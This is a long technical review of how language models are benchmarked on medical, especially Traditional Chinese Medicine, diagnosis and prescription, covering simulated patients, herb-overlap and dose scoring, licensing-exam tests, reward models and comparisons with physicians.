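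Testers also disagree about what a patient should say when the file has no answer. If the model asks about contact with farm animals and the file doesn't mention any, the patient in EviMed says it is unsure. The patient in MedDialogRubrics may make up a plausible answer that doesn't contradict the file. In MedRoundsQA, the patient denies any symptom that isn't in the file and otherwise says it doesn't know. An invented denial could lead a model away from the right diagnosis, and the test would count the error against the model.

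Simulated patients tend to be articulate, because language models write clearly unless told otherwise. MedRoundsQA measures how much this matters by giving the same case to simulated patients who speak differently. Diagnostic accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated patients than with the most educated. Poor command of the language also lowered accuracy, while the patient's mood made little difference. A test that uses only fluent patients will therefore overstate how well a model serves people who struggle to describe their symptoms. The less educated patients were also simulated by a language model, so the effect with real patients could be quite different.

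Evidence from real people suggests that the drop in accuracy could be large. In a randomised study with 1,298 participants, cited by Mohamed and colleagues, models working alone identified the condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%.

Researchers usually check whether a simulated patient keeps to the case file. In Gong and colleagues' simulator, the patient's hallucination rate was 0.129 with simple instructions, 0.076 when it was restricted to a list of facts, and 0.049 when a program also caught contradictions and made it correct them. If 0.049 is the share of answers with an error, and errors are independent, about 45% of consultations with 12 answers would still contain at least one error.

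The same check also rated how human the patient seemed. Its behaviour scored 0.689 with simple instructions and a perfect 1.000 when it had to follow the list of facts. The score presumably rises with consistency, which is useful in a test but is not a reliable sign that the patient is realistic.

Mohamed and colleagues compared three models in the role of the patient and chose DeepSeek-Chat, which followed the rules best or nearly best whichever model played the doctor. They then tested GPT-4o as the doctor with each patient model on 100 cases, and its accuracy varied by no more than two points. The choice of patient model therefore seems to matter little, but all three followed the same instructions and could be unrealistic in the same ways. Long and colleagues checked only that breaking a case into separate facts had not lost anything important. For every source, the success rate with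 the lists of facts was within 2.5 points of the rate with the original text.

None of these checks compares simulated patients with real ones. Researchers could do this by asking both groups the same questions and counting how many facts each reveals, or by having doctors try to tell the transcripts apart.

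## How can a Traditional Chinese Medicine diagnosis and prescription be scored?

Two TCM physicians can diagnose the same patient with different syndromes and prescribe different formulas without either being wrong. Most automatic scoring compares a model's answer with a single reference, so a low score may reflect either a bad prescription or a valid one that differs from the reference.

Suppose the tired patient with loose stools sees a physician who prescribes the ten herbs of *Shenling Baizhu San*, a classical formula built on the Four Gentlemen Decoction. A model names the four herbs in that decoction and eight that the physician didn't use, such as astragalus and dried tangerine peel. Four of its twelve herbs match, so precision is 4/12 (0.33), recall is 4/10 (0.40) and F1 is 0.36. Experts might well accept both formulas, since both strengthen the spleen and replenish *qi*.

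F1 also gives every herb the same weight. A model that left out all four main herbs but matched four minor ones would score 0.36 too, though its formula would be much harder to defend.

### How far practitioners agree

A good physician's score on such a test depends on how often physicians agree. In *Effects of Diagnostic Errors in Pattern Differentiation and Acupuncture Prescription*, six practitioners, five of them postgraduate professors, diagnosed simulated patients. They agreed only slightly on the syndrome and the acupuncture points, and most did no better than chance at naming the right syndrome. They did better at identifying the affected organ.

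That study did not involve herbs or real patients. But *Visual Agreement Analyses of Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Lo, Chiang and colleagues, 2012) also reports that earlier studies found low agreement among practitioners. *Interrater Reliability of Chinese Medicine Diagnosis in People with Prediabetes* cites studies in which practitioners diagnosed the same patients inconsistently. Some of this disagreement may occur because a case has several acceptable answers, and some may be error, but an agreement figure can't separate the two.

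The most useful number for scoring would be the F1 between two physicians' prescriptions for the same patient, but none of the benchmarks below reports it. A model that scored 0.33 against one physician would be doing nearly as well as a second physician if that number were about 0.35, but badly if it were 0.80.

### Matching a model's herbs to a physician's

*LingLanMedBench* has the most detailed scoring of prescriptions. Its 25,620 items make up 13 subtasks:

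| Part | Subtasks | Items |
|---|---|---|
| TCM licensing examination | 1 | 1,832 |
| Basic TCM knowledge | 3 | 5,840 |
| Ready-made Chinese medicines | 3 | 5,948 |
| Finding terms in clinical records and classical texts | 2 | 4,000 |
| Diagnosis and treatment, written freely | 1 | 2,000 |
| The same cases as five-option questions | 3 | 6,000 |

The 2,000 cases come from the records of well-known physicians. For each case, a model reads the findings and writes a syndrome, a treatment principle, and a list of herbs and their doses. The developers tested 14 models, mostly from 2025, without giving them any worked examples.

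They scored the free answers under two rules. Under the first, two terms match if one contains the other, so "ginseng" matches "ginseng root". The second also accepts terms that share most of their characters, with a character-level F1 of at least 0.7. The table gives the best score that any of the 14 models achieved:

| Task | Free answer, first rule (F1) | Free answer, tolerant rule (F1) | Five options (accuracy) |
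|---|---|---|---|
| Syndrome | 11.9 | 22.9 | 86.9% |
| Treatment principle | 14.8 | 22.5 | 80.4% |
| Prescription | 32.7 | 32.7 | 90.6% |

Allowing for differences in wording nearly doubled the best syndrome score but did not improve prescription scores, presumably because herb names are more standardized than syndrome names. The 2,000 cases have 1,562 different syndrome labels, so a model is unlikely to match the physician's wording exactly.

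Matching characters is a crude way to find synonyms. *Shenyin kuixu* (肾阴亏虚, deficiency of kidney *yin*) and *shenyang kuixu* (肾阳亏虚, deficiency of kidney *yang*) share three of their four characters, which gives them a character F1 of 0.75. The rule therefore counts them as the same syndrome, although *yin* deficiency calls for cooling, moistening herbs and *yang* deficiency for warming ones. *Pixu* (脾虚, spleen deficiency) and *piwei xuruo* (脾胃虚弱, weakness of the spleen and stomach) are much closer in meaning, but they don't match because their F1 is only 0.67. The developers acknowledge that the field has no synonym list broad enough to solve this problem.

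The first rule can also count a dangerous substitution as correct. In the pharmacopoeia, *chuanwu* (川乌) is raw aconite root, which is highly toxic, and *zhichuanwu* (制川乌) is the processed form that physicians normally use. One name contains the other, so a model that prescribed the raw root instead of the processed form would get full credit for that herb.

### Writing a prescription and recognising one

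Both GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B did much better on five-option questions than when they wrote prescriptions freely. GPT-5 had the best five-option score, 90.6%, but scored 32.0 on free prescriptions. Qwen3-235B had the best free prescription score, 32.7, and chose the right option 88.7% of the time.

The 32.7 is an average overlap between two lists of herbs, while the 90.6% is the share of questions answered correctly, so the same model can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that would prescribe four of the physician's ten herbs can easily pick out the physician's formula if each wrong option contains only one or two of the herbs it would prescribe.

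The wrong options may also have been fairly easy to reject. The developers found the 1,000 cases most similar to the patient's, then took the wrong options from the less similar of these to keep the right answer distinct.

The contrast shows that models are much better at recognising a suitable formula than at reproducing one physician's choice. A herb can be missing from the reference and still suit the patient, so the results don't show that two thirds of a model's herbs are wrong. The 90.6% score also doesn't mean that a model would prescribe well nine times out of ten, because in a clinic it wouldn't be choosing from five formulas of which one is known to be right.

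On the 400 hardest cases, the best scores fell to 20.3 for free prescriptions and 56.8% for the five-option version. Part of this drop was inevitable because the developers chose these cases by how badly the same 14 models had done on them.

The results for BianCang-14B, a TCM model that was not among the 14, suggest how much this matters. It and Qwen3-32B both scored 91.2% on the full set of licensing questions, but on the hard ones BianCang scored 73.5% and Qwen3-32B 62.3%. BianCang may be better at hard questions, or it may have scored higher because the questions were not selected for its mistakes.

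The overall score also depends heavily on the averaging method. *LingLanMedBench* gives DeepSeek-R1 a score of 51.1, the mean of 42 figures, 20 of which come from the 2,000 freely written cases. If the seven task types counted equally, the score would be about 64.

### Scoring the doses

A formula with the right herbs can still be useless or harmful at the wrong doses. *LingLanMedBench* measures dose in two ways, and the simpler is the mean absolute error:

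dose error = sum of the differences in grams / number of matched herbs

Suppose the physician prescribes the Four Gentlemen Decoction at 9, 9, 9 and 6 grams, and the model names the same herbs at 18, 18, 18 and 12. The error is (9 + 9 + 9 + 6)/4, or 8.25 grams. The second measure, cosine similarity, compares proportions:

cosine similarity = sum of (model's dose × physician's dose) / (√sum of squared model doses × √sum of squared physician doses)

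Here it equals a perfect 1 because the model doubled every dose, which kept the proportions the same. Doses that were all too high or all too low were a common error in the test, so neither measure is enough on its own.

The dose error is seriously flawed because it covers only herbs that match, and the developers set it to zero when none do. TCMChat matched almost no herbs and had a dose error of 0.0 grams, which the developers warn readers not to interpret as a perfect score.

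The same rule can distort the scores of models that match some herbs. If a model is wrong by 6 grams in half its cases and matches nothing in the other half, those unmatched cases count as zero error and its average is 3 grams, better than a model that is wrong by 4 grams in every case. On the hard cases, GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest dose error of the eight larger models (3.7 grams) but the lowest prescription score (14.7), while GPT-5 had the largest error (4.9 grams) and the highest prescription score. The zeros may partly explain why the two rankings disagree. Leaving out the cases with no match, and reporting how many there were, would fix the problem.

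Even a correctly calculated average dose error counts a gram the same for every herb. An error of 4 grams hardly matters for poria, whose usual range is 10 to 15 grams, but the pharmacopoeia limits asarum to 3 grams because it is toxic. *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative margin, accepting any dose within 40% of the reference. That allows 5.4 to 12.6 grams for a reference dose of 9 grams, but only 1.2 to 2.8 grams for a reference dose of 2 grams.

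*Lingdan-V2* applied the *LingLanMedBench* scoring to 4,348 private records of spleen and stomach disease. Because the records are private, they are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but outside researchers can't check the scores. Each record also still has only one physician's prescription as its reference.

### Questions with one agreed answer

Examination questions avoid the problem of several good answers. *TCMQA* (September 2026) has 38,279 questions from past licensing papers and practice examinations, and 101 licensed practitioners answered about 150 each. Three practitioners independently answered each of 4,801 questions, and their majority vote was right 64.94% of the time. On these questions, the best of 29 models, Qwen2-7B, scored 86.73%. Eight other models also beat the practitioners, and all nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest model tested had only 14.8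 billion parameters, so current leading models would probably do better.

The practitioners' score is a modest standard, since they spent a median of 23.5 seconds per question and had presumably not revised for the examination. The best model led them by 37 points on regulations, their weakest subject (87.9% to 50.9%), but by only about 15 points on diagnosis and syndromes, their strongest, where they scored 73.0%. Much of the model's overall lead therefore comes from memorised material that a practitioner can look up.

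Practitioners and models also found different questions hard. Practitioners agreed with one another about which questions were hard far more than chance would predict, but each model agreed with the practitioners' majority vote almost no more than chance would predict (kappa between −0.017 and 0.023). Models agreed more with one another than with the practitioners (kappa between 0.06 and 0.23 for each pair).

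The practitioners were right and Qwen2-7B wrong on 8.4% of the questions. If their results were unrelated, this figure would be 0.649 × 0.133, or 8.6%. Whether a practitioner answered a question correctly therefore barely predicts whether the model did. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a model that has seen the answer can repeat it however hard the question is. *TCMQA* doesn't test for memorisation directly.

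To guard against memorisation, Cheng and colleagues included 600 new questions written by TCM practitioners in *TCM-Eval*, alongside 5,499 from ten years of licensing papers. Kimi K2 scored 93.3% on all 6,099 questions but 79.7% on the new ones, perhaps because it had seen the old ones before. DeepSeek-R1, however, scored slightly higher on the new questions (90.6%) than overall (89.0%). The new questions may also differ in difficulty, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that a model had memorised the others.

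ZhiMingTang-M1, the team's own model, scored highest, at 96.3%. It also led on the new questions, at 95.7%, but the team had designed those to follow the style of the official examination, and the model had been trained on mock papers for that examination.

A model's score can differ widely between benchmarks even when the questions have fixed answers. Baichuan-M2 scored 55.6% on *TCM-Eval* and 89.8% on the licensing questions in *LingLanMedBench*, though both draw on past papers of the same examination. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model, had a similar gap (61.1% and 88.8%), but DeepSeek-R1's two scores were only 6 points apart. The questions may differ in difficulty, and the teams may have run the models or read their answers differently.

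### Marking a case as an examiner would

The practical part of the TCM licensing examination includes written cases, for which examiners can give partial credit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI tutors ready for the TCM classroom?*, gave 115 of these cases to seven models between February and April 2026. Two TCM experts, who didn't know which model had written which answer, marked seven parts of each answer: the disease, the syndrome, the evidence for both, similar syndromes to rule out, the treatment method, the name of the prescription, and its herbs and preparation.

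SparkDesk-v3.5, from the Chinese company iFlytek, came last of the seven on multiple-choice questions (74.6%) and first on the cases (94.1%). Qwen3-Max came second on the multiple-choice questions (88.2%) and second last on the cases (79.8%). As in the study of TCM for stroke, the multiple-choice ranking poorly predicted how well the models answered the cases.

All seven models scored at least 78.9% on the cases, far above the free-answer scores in *LingLanMedBench*. Examination cases usually show one syndrome clearly and have a standard formula, whereas a famous physician's records contain many personal adjustments. The experts could also credit sound reasoning that led to a different herb.

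Some of the high scores may come from models having seen the answers in training, since the cases came from examinations held between 2016 and 2025. The three best models all had BLEU-4 scores above 65%, which means that their answers shared many sequences of four text units with the official answers. That is a striking amount of overlap, even for TCM answers, which use many set phrases.

Marking each part separately also reveals contradictions that a list of herbs alone would not show. In one case, a model correctly diagnosed liver fire invading the lung but prescribed a formula for a different liver syndrome, rising liver *yang*.

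### A reward model for prescriptions

In *A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the expert's judgement. Their benchmark, TCM-BEST4SDT, has 300 clinical cases and 300 multiple-choice questions on basic knowledge, medical ethics and safe behaviour. It scores each case on 14 points, from the cause of the disease to warnings about pregnancy.

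To allow for patients with more than one syndrome, the benchmark offers ten options and accepts several. The score is

syndrome score = correct options chosen / (all correct options + wrong options chosen)

If a patient has two syndromes and the model names one of them plus a wrong one, it scores 1/(2 + 1), or 0.33. This method gives credit for a secondary syndrome, but it still uses one fixed set of right answers for each patient.

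Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-14B as a reward model, which scores how well a prescription suits a syndrome. They trained it on expert judgements of 10,000 examples, each with one syndrome and six candidate prescriptions. TCM experts rated each candidate as a good or poor match, explained why, and noted incompatible herbs, unsafe ingredients and risks in pregnancy.

The reward model can in principle give a high score to a good formula that shares no herbs with the reference. For a patient with spleen *qi* deficiency, it could score both the physician's ten herbs and the language model's twelve highly. This is an advantage over F1 if the reward model's scores are sound.

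Li and colleagues report no comparison between the reward model and experts on prescriptions the model had not seen in training. They note instead that larger Qwen3 models scored higher on the benchmark than smaller ones. This is weak support for the scoring method, because larger models do better on almost any test, including crudely scored ones.

The reward model's scores could be wrong for several reasons. Its training examples pair a prescription with a syndrome rather than a full patient description, so it may give a high score to a formula that suits the syndrome but not a frail 80-year-old who takes warfarin. If the poor candidates in training were obviously poor, it may not have learned to detect a subtle mistake, such as one unsuitable herb in a familiar formula. It may also score famous formulas higher than sensible adjustments to them. And because it is a Qwen3 model, it may give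 higher scores to prescriptions from the other Qwen3 models in the test, as some judges in HealthBench did with their own answers.

A direct check would be to show experts pairs of unfamiliar prescriptions for the same patient, ask which they prefer, and count how often the reward model scores that one higher. The pairs should include formulas that are nearly right, because those are the hardest to judge.

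### Scoring against guidelines

Many experts agree on a clinical guideline, so it is a fairer standard than one physician's prescription. In *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, Zhao, Lai and colleagues (2025) randomly picked ten Chinese medicine guidelines on conditions from gout to viral pneumonia in children. They wrote 150 questions and put them to eight models in Chinese and English. Experts marked each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

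These are the mean marks in Chinese for four of the models:

| Model | Medicine for a given syndrome (40 questions) | Specific prescriptions (80) | Theory (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 4.62 | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.15 | 4.43 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 4.25 | 3.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 3.50 | 2.90 | 4.53 |

All eight models did better in Chinese than in English. On the task closest to prescribing, choosing a medicine for a syndrome, the differences between the models' scores in Chinese could be due to chance. The averages also include some very bad answers. GPT-4o had a respectable mean of 3.90 on this task, but at least a quarter of its answers got the lowest possible mark.

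The two experts who marked the syndrome questions agreed every time, and the five who marked the rest agreed well, with a kappa of 0.70. The markers agreed far more than practitioners usually do when they diagnose patients, probably because they all had the same guideline and the questions already supplied much of the diagnosis.

A guideline score measures agreement with the recommendation, which isn't always the same as good advice. Weaker models often lost marks because they declined to recommend a treatment and told the user to see a professional. That answer is useless to a physician, but it may be the best one for someone at home with chest pain.

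Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that guidelines don't capture how far TCM adapts treatment to the individual. A physician who changes three herbs to treat a patient's insomnia departs from the guideline, perhaps for a good reason. Guidelines are therefore better for identifying a clearly unsuitable formula than for ranking several reasonable ones.

### Checking for dangerous combinations

Some errors can be found without a reference prescription. TCM has two traditional lists of herbs that physicians should not combine, the Eighteen Incompatibilities and the Nineteen Antagonisms. Liquorice, for instance, is incompatible with the purgative root *gansui*. A program can check any prescription for these pairs, and *ZhiFangDanTai* (2025) includes a compliance rate based on the two lists.

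Chen and colleagues built a similar check that also recognises alternative names for herbs. A prescription starts with a safety score of 1 and loses 0.5 for an incompatible pair, 0.3 for an antagonistic pair and 0.1 for a highly toxic herb. They then combine safety with accuracy:

prescription score = 0.30 × herb F1 + 0.35 × dose accuracy + 0.15 × herb overlap + 0.10 × reasonable number of herbs + 0.10 × safety

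Safety has little effect on this score. An incompatible pair of herbs lowers it by only 0.05 points, and nux vomica seeds, which contain strychnine, lower it by 0.01. A model could more than offset either penalty by matching a few more of the physician's herbs. A prescription that fails a safety check should instead count as unusable, as unsafe texts do in LLMEval-Med.

Chen and colleagues report violations separately, using 53 prompts designed to provoke them. After training on safe and unsafe prescriptions, the share of answers that broke the rules rose from 13.2% to 18.9% for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, but fell for most of the other models. The unsafe training examples were ordinary prescriptions with a forbidden herb added, which may not have prepared the models for subtler prompts.

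The traditional lists also have exceptions, although Chen and colleagues describe them as pharmacological facts. *Haizao Yuhu Tang*, a classical formula for goitre, combines seaweed with liquorice, which the Eighteen Incompatibilities forbid, so an automatic check would reject it. The lists also predate modern drugs, so a prescription can pass the check and still interact dangerously with a patient's warfarin. A useful check would add dose limits, account for pregnancy, kidney and liver disease, and Western medicines, and send disputed combinations to a pharmacist.

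### Several accepted answers and expert panels

The simplest change to F1 would be to have several physicians prescribe for each patient and score the model against the accepted formula it matches best. The model's twelve herbs scored 0.36 against the first physician's formula. If a second physician prescribed eleven herbs and nine of them matched the model's, the score would be 2 × 9/(12 + 11), or 0.78.

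The same prescriptions would also show how far the physicians agree with each other, a figure that existing benchmarks lack. The main drawback is that no list of accepted formulas is complete. A sensible answer that none of the physicians thought of would get a low score, and adding references makes a mediocre answer more likely to match one by chance.

A panel of experts can judge an unexpected formula on its merits. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, five senior specialists judged reports without knowing who had written them. The prescriptions of highly rated models still differed from the physicians' in herbs and doses, which shows that expert approval and overlap with a reference measure different things.

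But expert panels are slow. The 14 models in *LingLanMedBench* wrote 28,000 prescriptions. If three experts each spent three minutes on every prescription, scoring them would take 4,200 hours of expert time, and every new model would require another round. A panel could instead score a few hundred cases, and those scores could also be used to check whether a reward model can be trusted with the rest. Panels also have their own bias, since experts from one school of TCM may mark down a formula from another.

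### What happens to the patient

Every method so far measures agreement with TCM authorities in some form. Scoring by patient outcomes would avoid this, but old records only contain outcomes for the treatment the patient received. If a patient recovered after taking the ten herbs a physician prescribed, the record doesn't show what would have happened with the twelve herbs the model chose.

Researchers would need a trial that randomly assigned patients to a physician working alone or to a physician using the model, then compared the two groups' symptoms and side effects. Such trials are rare in any field of medicine. A review cited in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* found that only 19 of 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025 were prospective randomised trials.

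A TCM trial would also need a third group that took a placebo. Without it, if patients did equally well with and without the model, researchers couldn't tell whether both sets of prescriptions had worked or neither had.

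## Do specialised models do better than general ones, and than physicians?

In a 2026 test on written TCM cases, large general models scored higher than practising physicians, and three of the four specialised models came last. Those three were older and probably much smaller than the general models, which weakens the evidence against specialised training. When testers compare a specialised model with the general model it was built from, they find gains on some tasks and losses on others.

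### The arguments for and against specialised training

Doctors in China follow Chinese guidelines, prescribe the drugs that Chinese pharmacies stock, and write records in their own shorthand. The usual argument for specialised training is that general models are trained on too little of this material, and on even less about the syndromes, herbs and doses of traditional Chinese medicine (TCM).

Training on Chinese text does seem to help. On the TCM licensing questions in *LingLanMedBench*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.1%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 91.2% with about a quarter of the parameters. Both are general models, so a hospital could get much of the benefit of Chinese text by choosing a Chinese general model with no extra medical training.

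The case for specialised models is stronger on cost. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines needs a model small enough to run there. *Baichuan-M2* reports that its 32-billion-parameter model scored higher on HealthBench than GPT-OSS-120B. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside support. It tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, and Baichuan-M2 did better than two much larger general models, MiniMax M2 and GLM-4.5 Air. Its successor, Baichuan-M3, was noticeably cheaper to run than the general model it was built from, because it wrote less reasoning before answering.

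The main argument against specialised training is that general models keep improving, so a newer one may overtake a model that a developer has spent months training on medicine. BianCang-14B, for example, was built on Qwen2.5, and Qwen3-14B is a general model of the same size from the next generation. On *LingLanMedBench*, BianCang did better on the licensing questions (91.2% to 87.6%), but its prescriptions matched the physicians' less closely (an F1 of 22.4, compared with 29.8). A developer can repeat the training on each newer base model, but has to pay for it each time.

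### Sixteen models and sixty physicians

*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* has the most direct comparison of general models, specialised models and doctors. The test used 60 cases chosen from 349 outpatient cases collected from 62 hospitals. The cases had not been published, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

The 60 physicians came from 47 hospitals and had practised for an average of 13.5 years. Each diagnosed six cases, preferably ones that suited their specialty, and six physicians diagnosed each case. The 16 models, all available by 1 September 2025, each diagnosed every case. Twelve were general models, and four were TCM-oriented: BenCao, BianCang, Huatuo and HuatuoGPT-2.

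Physicians and models received the same written record, including tongue and pulse findings and test results, and filled in the same form. Five senior TCM experts then marked the reports without knowing who had written them. They gave separate marks from 1 to 5 for nine items, including the diagnosis, the instructions for taking the medicine and the medical advice.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.667 points above the physicians' mean, averaged over the nine items. Claude Opus 4 led the physicians by 0.629 and GPT-5 by 0.627. These are the results case by case for the five leading models:

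| Model | Average rank | Cases won against the physicians, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.34 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 4.83 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.92 | 57 |
| OpenAI o3 | 4.96 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.28 | 57 |

The rank is a model's position among 17 competitors (the 16 models and the physicians' average). The physicians had an average rank of 13.18. Two ranks must differ by about 3.19 for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance, so the test doesn't show which of these five models is best. Only HuatuoGPT-2, BianCang and Huatuo did clearly worse than the physicians, and they won almost no cases.

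A win means the model scored higher than the mean score of the six physicians who diagnosed the case. DeepSeek-R1 also outscored an average of 5.7 of the six physicians individually.

The models' lead tended to be larger on cases where the physicians scored poorly. The researchers take this as a sign that models keep their advantage on hard cases. But if six physicians do badly on a case by chance, the models will look relatively strong on it, so this finding needs to be tested on a larger sample.

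### What the marks rewarded

The leading models' largest gains were in medical advice and instructions for taking the medicine, where several led by more than a point. A model can write out how to boil the herbs and what to eat with no extra effort, while a busy physician may write little about these and may tell the patient in person instead.

The advice and instructions items probably don't account for DeepSeek-R1's whole lead. Its average lead of 0.667 over nine items adds up to 6 points. If it had led by 1.5 points on each of these two items, it would still have led by an average of 0.43 on the other seven.

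Long, tidy answers may generally have earned higher marks, but length alone can't explain the ranking. GPT-5 wrote the longest reports, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with reports that were fairly concise for a model.

The experts could also have guessed which reports came from models. ChatGPT often added explanations in brackets, and Gemini sometimes left fragments of English reasoning in a Chinese report or labelled a treatment "for reference only". Few physicians write like this. Hiding the names was therefore only a partial safeguard, though it is unclear whether recognising a model would have raised or lowered its marks.

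The experts' marks were reliable on average, but individual experts often disagreed about the physicians' prescriptions. The study reports the reliability of the five experts' average mark, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If this is R, the reliability of a single expert is

reliability of one expert = R / (5 − 4R)

R was 0.668 for the physicians' prescriptions, which gives only 0.29 for one expert, and 0.903 for the models' prescriptions, which gives 0.65. The models' reports were probably easier to tell apart because they ranged from excellent to very poor. Averaging over 60 cases removes much of the disagreement between experts, but their verdict on any one prescription is much less certain.

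The physicians were also working under unusual conditions. They couldn't question or examine the patient and had to rely on another doctor's description of the tongue and pulse. Many were also working outside their usual practice. Eleven were paediatricians, although the youngest patient was 26, and another 18 specialised in acupuncture or *tuina* (therapeutic massage), where herbs may play a smaller part. Physicians who prescribe herbs to adults every day might have done better.

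The models' lead is still too large and consistent to dismiss. It is good evidence that, given a complete record, the best general models of 2025 could write a TCM report that senior experts preferred to the average physician's. It is much weaker evidence of how well they would do in a consultation, where someone has to obtain that record first.

In a smaller experiment, seven junior physicians diagnosed the cases alone and then again with DeepSeek's suggestions. All seven improved, by an average of 0.836 points. However, no comparison group repeated the diagnoses without DeepSeek, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the cases twice. The physicians may also have copied DeepSeek's answers, which would raise their scores without improving their judgement.

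### Herbs, doses and invented details

The experts liked the leading models' reports, but the models' prescriptions differed from the physicians' in ways that could affect patients. Most of the leading general models prescribed more herbs and a higher total dose than the physicians, who usually paid more attention to cost. Some of the models' prescriptions included expensive herbs, such as ginseng and dendrobium, or products from protected animals, such as pangolin scales.

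The models also included a few common herbs in their prescriptions more often than the physicians did: liquorice by 26 percentage points, codonopsis by 22 and poria by 17.5. These are three of the four herbs in the Four Gentlemen Decoction, counting codonopsis as the usual substitute for ginseng. The models may have defaulted to common textbook herbs when they were uncertain.

The largest difference in dose was for bupleurum root. In the 37 cases where both groups prescribed it, the models' average dose was 7.56 grams higher. The pharmacopoeia's usual range is 3 to 10 grams, so the models' average would be above the maximum even if the physicians had averaged only 3 grams. The physicians prescribed more of several other herbs, including about 3.3 grams more Chinese yam, but that difference is much less worrying because yam is a mild herb.

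Physicians often planned to adjust the treatment at a follow-up visit, while the models tended to present a finished answer. A doctor who will see the patient again next week can reasonably start with a short formula. The test marked only the first prescription, so physicians got little credit for planning to adjust it.

General models also added diagnoses and details to the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia to a case of cough, then included a herb for sleep in the prescription. In a kidney case, GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation, high uric acid and a history of anticoagulant treatment.

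The researchers call these additions hallucinations, but they illustrate them by comparing the models' output with the physicians' reports. In the kidney case, o3 also mentioned anticoagulants. Two models are unlikely to invent the same unusual detail, so it may have been in the record and the physicians may have left it out. The study gives examples of such additions but doesn't report how often they occurred.

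### The same answer for different patients

The three weakest specialised models had a more basic problem in that they gave many patients the same answer. BianCang diagnosed *feiwei*, a wasting disease of the lungs in TCM, in 42 of the 60 cases, including those of a patient with kidney disease and another with metastatic breast cancer. HuatuoGPT-2 prescribed *Tianma Gouteng* decoction in 32 cases and diagnosed acute hepatitis with jaundice in 17, including that of a woman whose period was late. Huatuo repeated one diagnosis and nearly the same prescription across unrelated cases.

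A hospital shouldn't use a model that behaves like this. Lack of TCM knowledge is probably not the whole explanation, at least for BianCang, whose 14-billion-parameter version chose the right syndrome from five options in 80.7% of cases on *LingLanMedBench*. BianCang may have been unable to handle a long record and a nine-part form. The researchers also gave every model an example of the required format, and small models sometimes copy an example's content instead of just following its format. Copying can't explain everything, though, because the diagnoses and formulas that BianCang repeated were different from those that HuatuoGPT-2 repeated.

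The study doesn't state the sizes of these models. BianCang has versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Huatuo and HuatuoGPT-2 date from 2023, before models that write out long reasoning became common. The researchers considered 11 TCM models and chose four that they could run, which excluded privately held systems. The result therefore shows that these three models were poor, but it doesn't rule out that a current, large model would benefit from TCM training.

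### Comparing each model with its own base

The effect of a model's size can be mistaken for the effect of medical training. In *MedBench v5*, Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5 scored 43.9 on text tasks, while the general models scored between 65.9 and 69.2. But MedGemma 1.5 has only 4 billion parameters. When Warner and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3 4B, the general model it came from, MedGemma had a higher win rate (roughly the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins), at 0.376 to 0.321.

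BenCao and GPT-4o are the only specialised and general models of the same size in the study of TCM physicians, because BenCao is GPT-4o with added instructions and reference texts. BenCao had the better average rank, but GPT-4o beat the physicians in more cases (50, against BenCao's 46). This can happen because the average rank depends on all 17 competitors, not only the physicians.

The difference of four wins could easily be due to chance. If two equally good models had different results in only four cases, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. BenCao's better rank is modest evidence that good instructions help, but it is little evidence about the effect of training because BenCao's developers did not change GPT-4o's parameters. The study's lead author helped develop BenCao. That can't explain why other companies' models won, but outsiders should confirm BenCao's advantage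 over GPT-4o.

Warner and colleagues provide cleaner pairs for the Baichuan models and for AntAngelMed, a medical model that came from Ant's Ling Flash 2.0:

| Specialised model and its base | Win rate on fixed-answer tests | Win rate on open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 and Qwen2.5-32B | 0.552 and 0.500 | Base not tested |
| Baichuan-M3 and Qwen3-235B | 0.598 and 0.603 | 0.568 and 0.516 |
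| AntAngelMed and Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 and 0.517 | Neither tested |

M2's gain may come partly from learning to reason at length, because the version of Qwen2.5 in the comparison was not a reasoning model. A newer general model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, narrowly beat M2 on the fixed-answer tests (0.559), though M2 was well ahead on the open-ended ones (0.476 to 0.413). AntAngelMed's gain is uncertain because the paper also gives the pair's win rates as 0.489 and 0.487, which would mean almost no gain.

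The comparison between M3 and its general counterpart is the most informative, since both models are large and reason before answering. Medical training left M3's fixed-answer results almost unchanged and clearly improved its open-ended ones. This may mean that M3 gives better advice, but it may also reflect Baichuan's training with rubrics, since the open-ended tests include HealthBench, which is graded with rubrics. Most of the benchmarks are in English, so they don't measure the local knowledge that is supposed to give Chinese medical models an advantage.

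Specialised training can also make a model worse. *LingLanMedBench* includes a version of Lingdan that Lingdan's developers fine-tuned from Baichuan2-13B-Chat to answer questions about ready-made Chinese medicines. It scored 28.3% on single-choice questions about those medicines, compared with 41.6% for the base model, and its F1 on free-form prescriptions was 1.6, compared with 15.6. Bias against Lingdan is unlikely to explain this, because some of its developers also worked on the benchmark. The model had probably learned the format of its training examples so thoroughly that it could no longer follow other instructions.

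In other pairs of specialised and general models, the effect of specialisation also depends on the task. HuatuoGPT-II beat its base on CMB's examination questions but not on the written cases, and Meditron beat Llama on full records but not in consultations.

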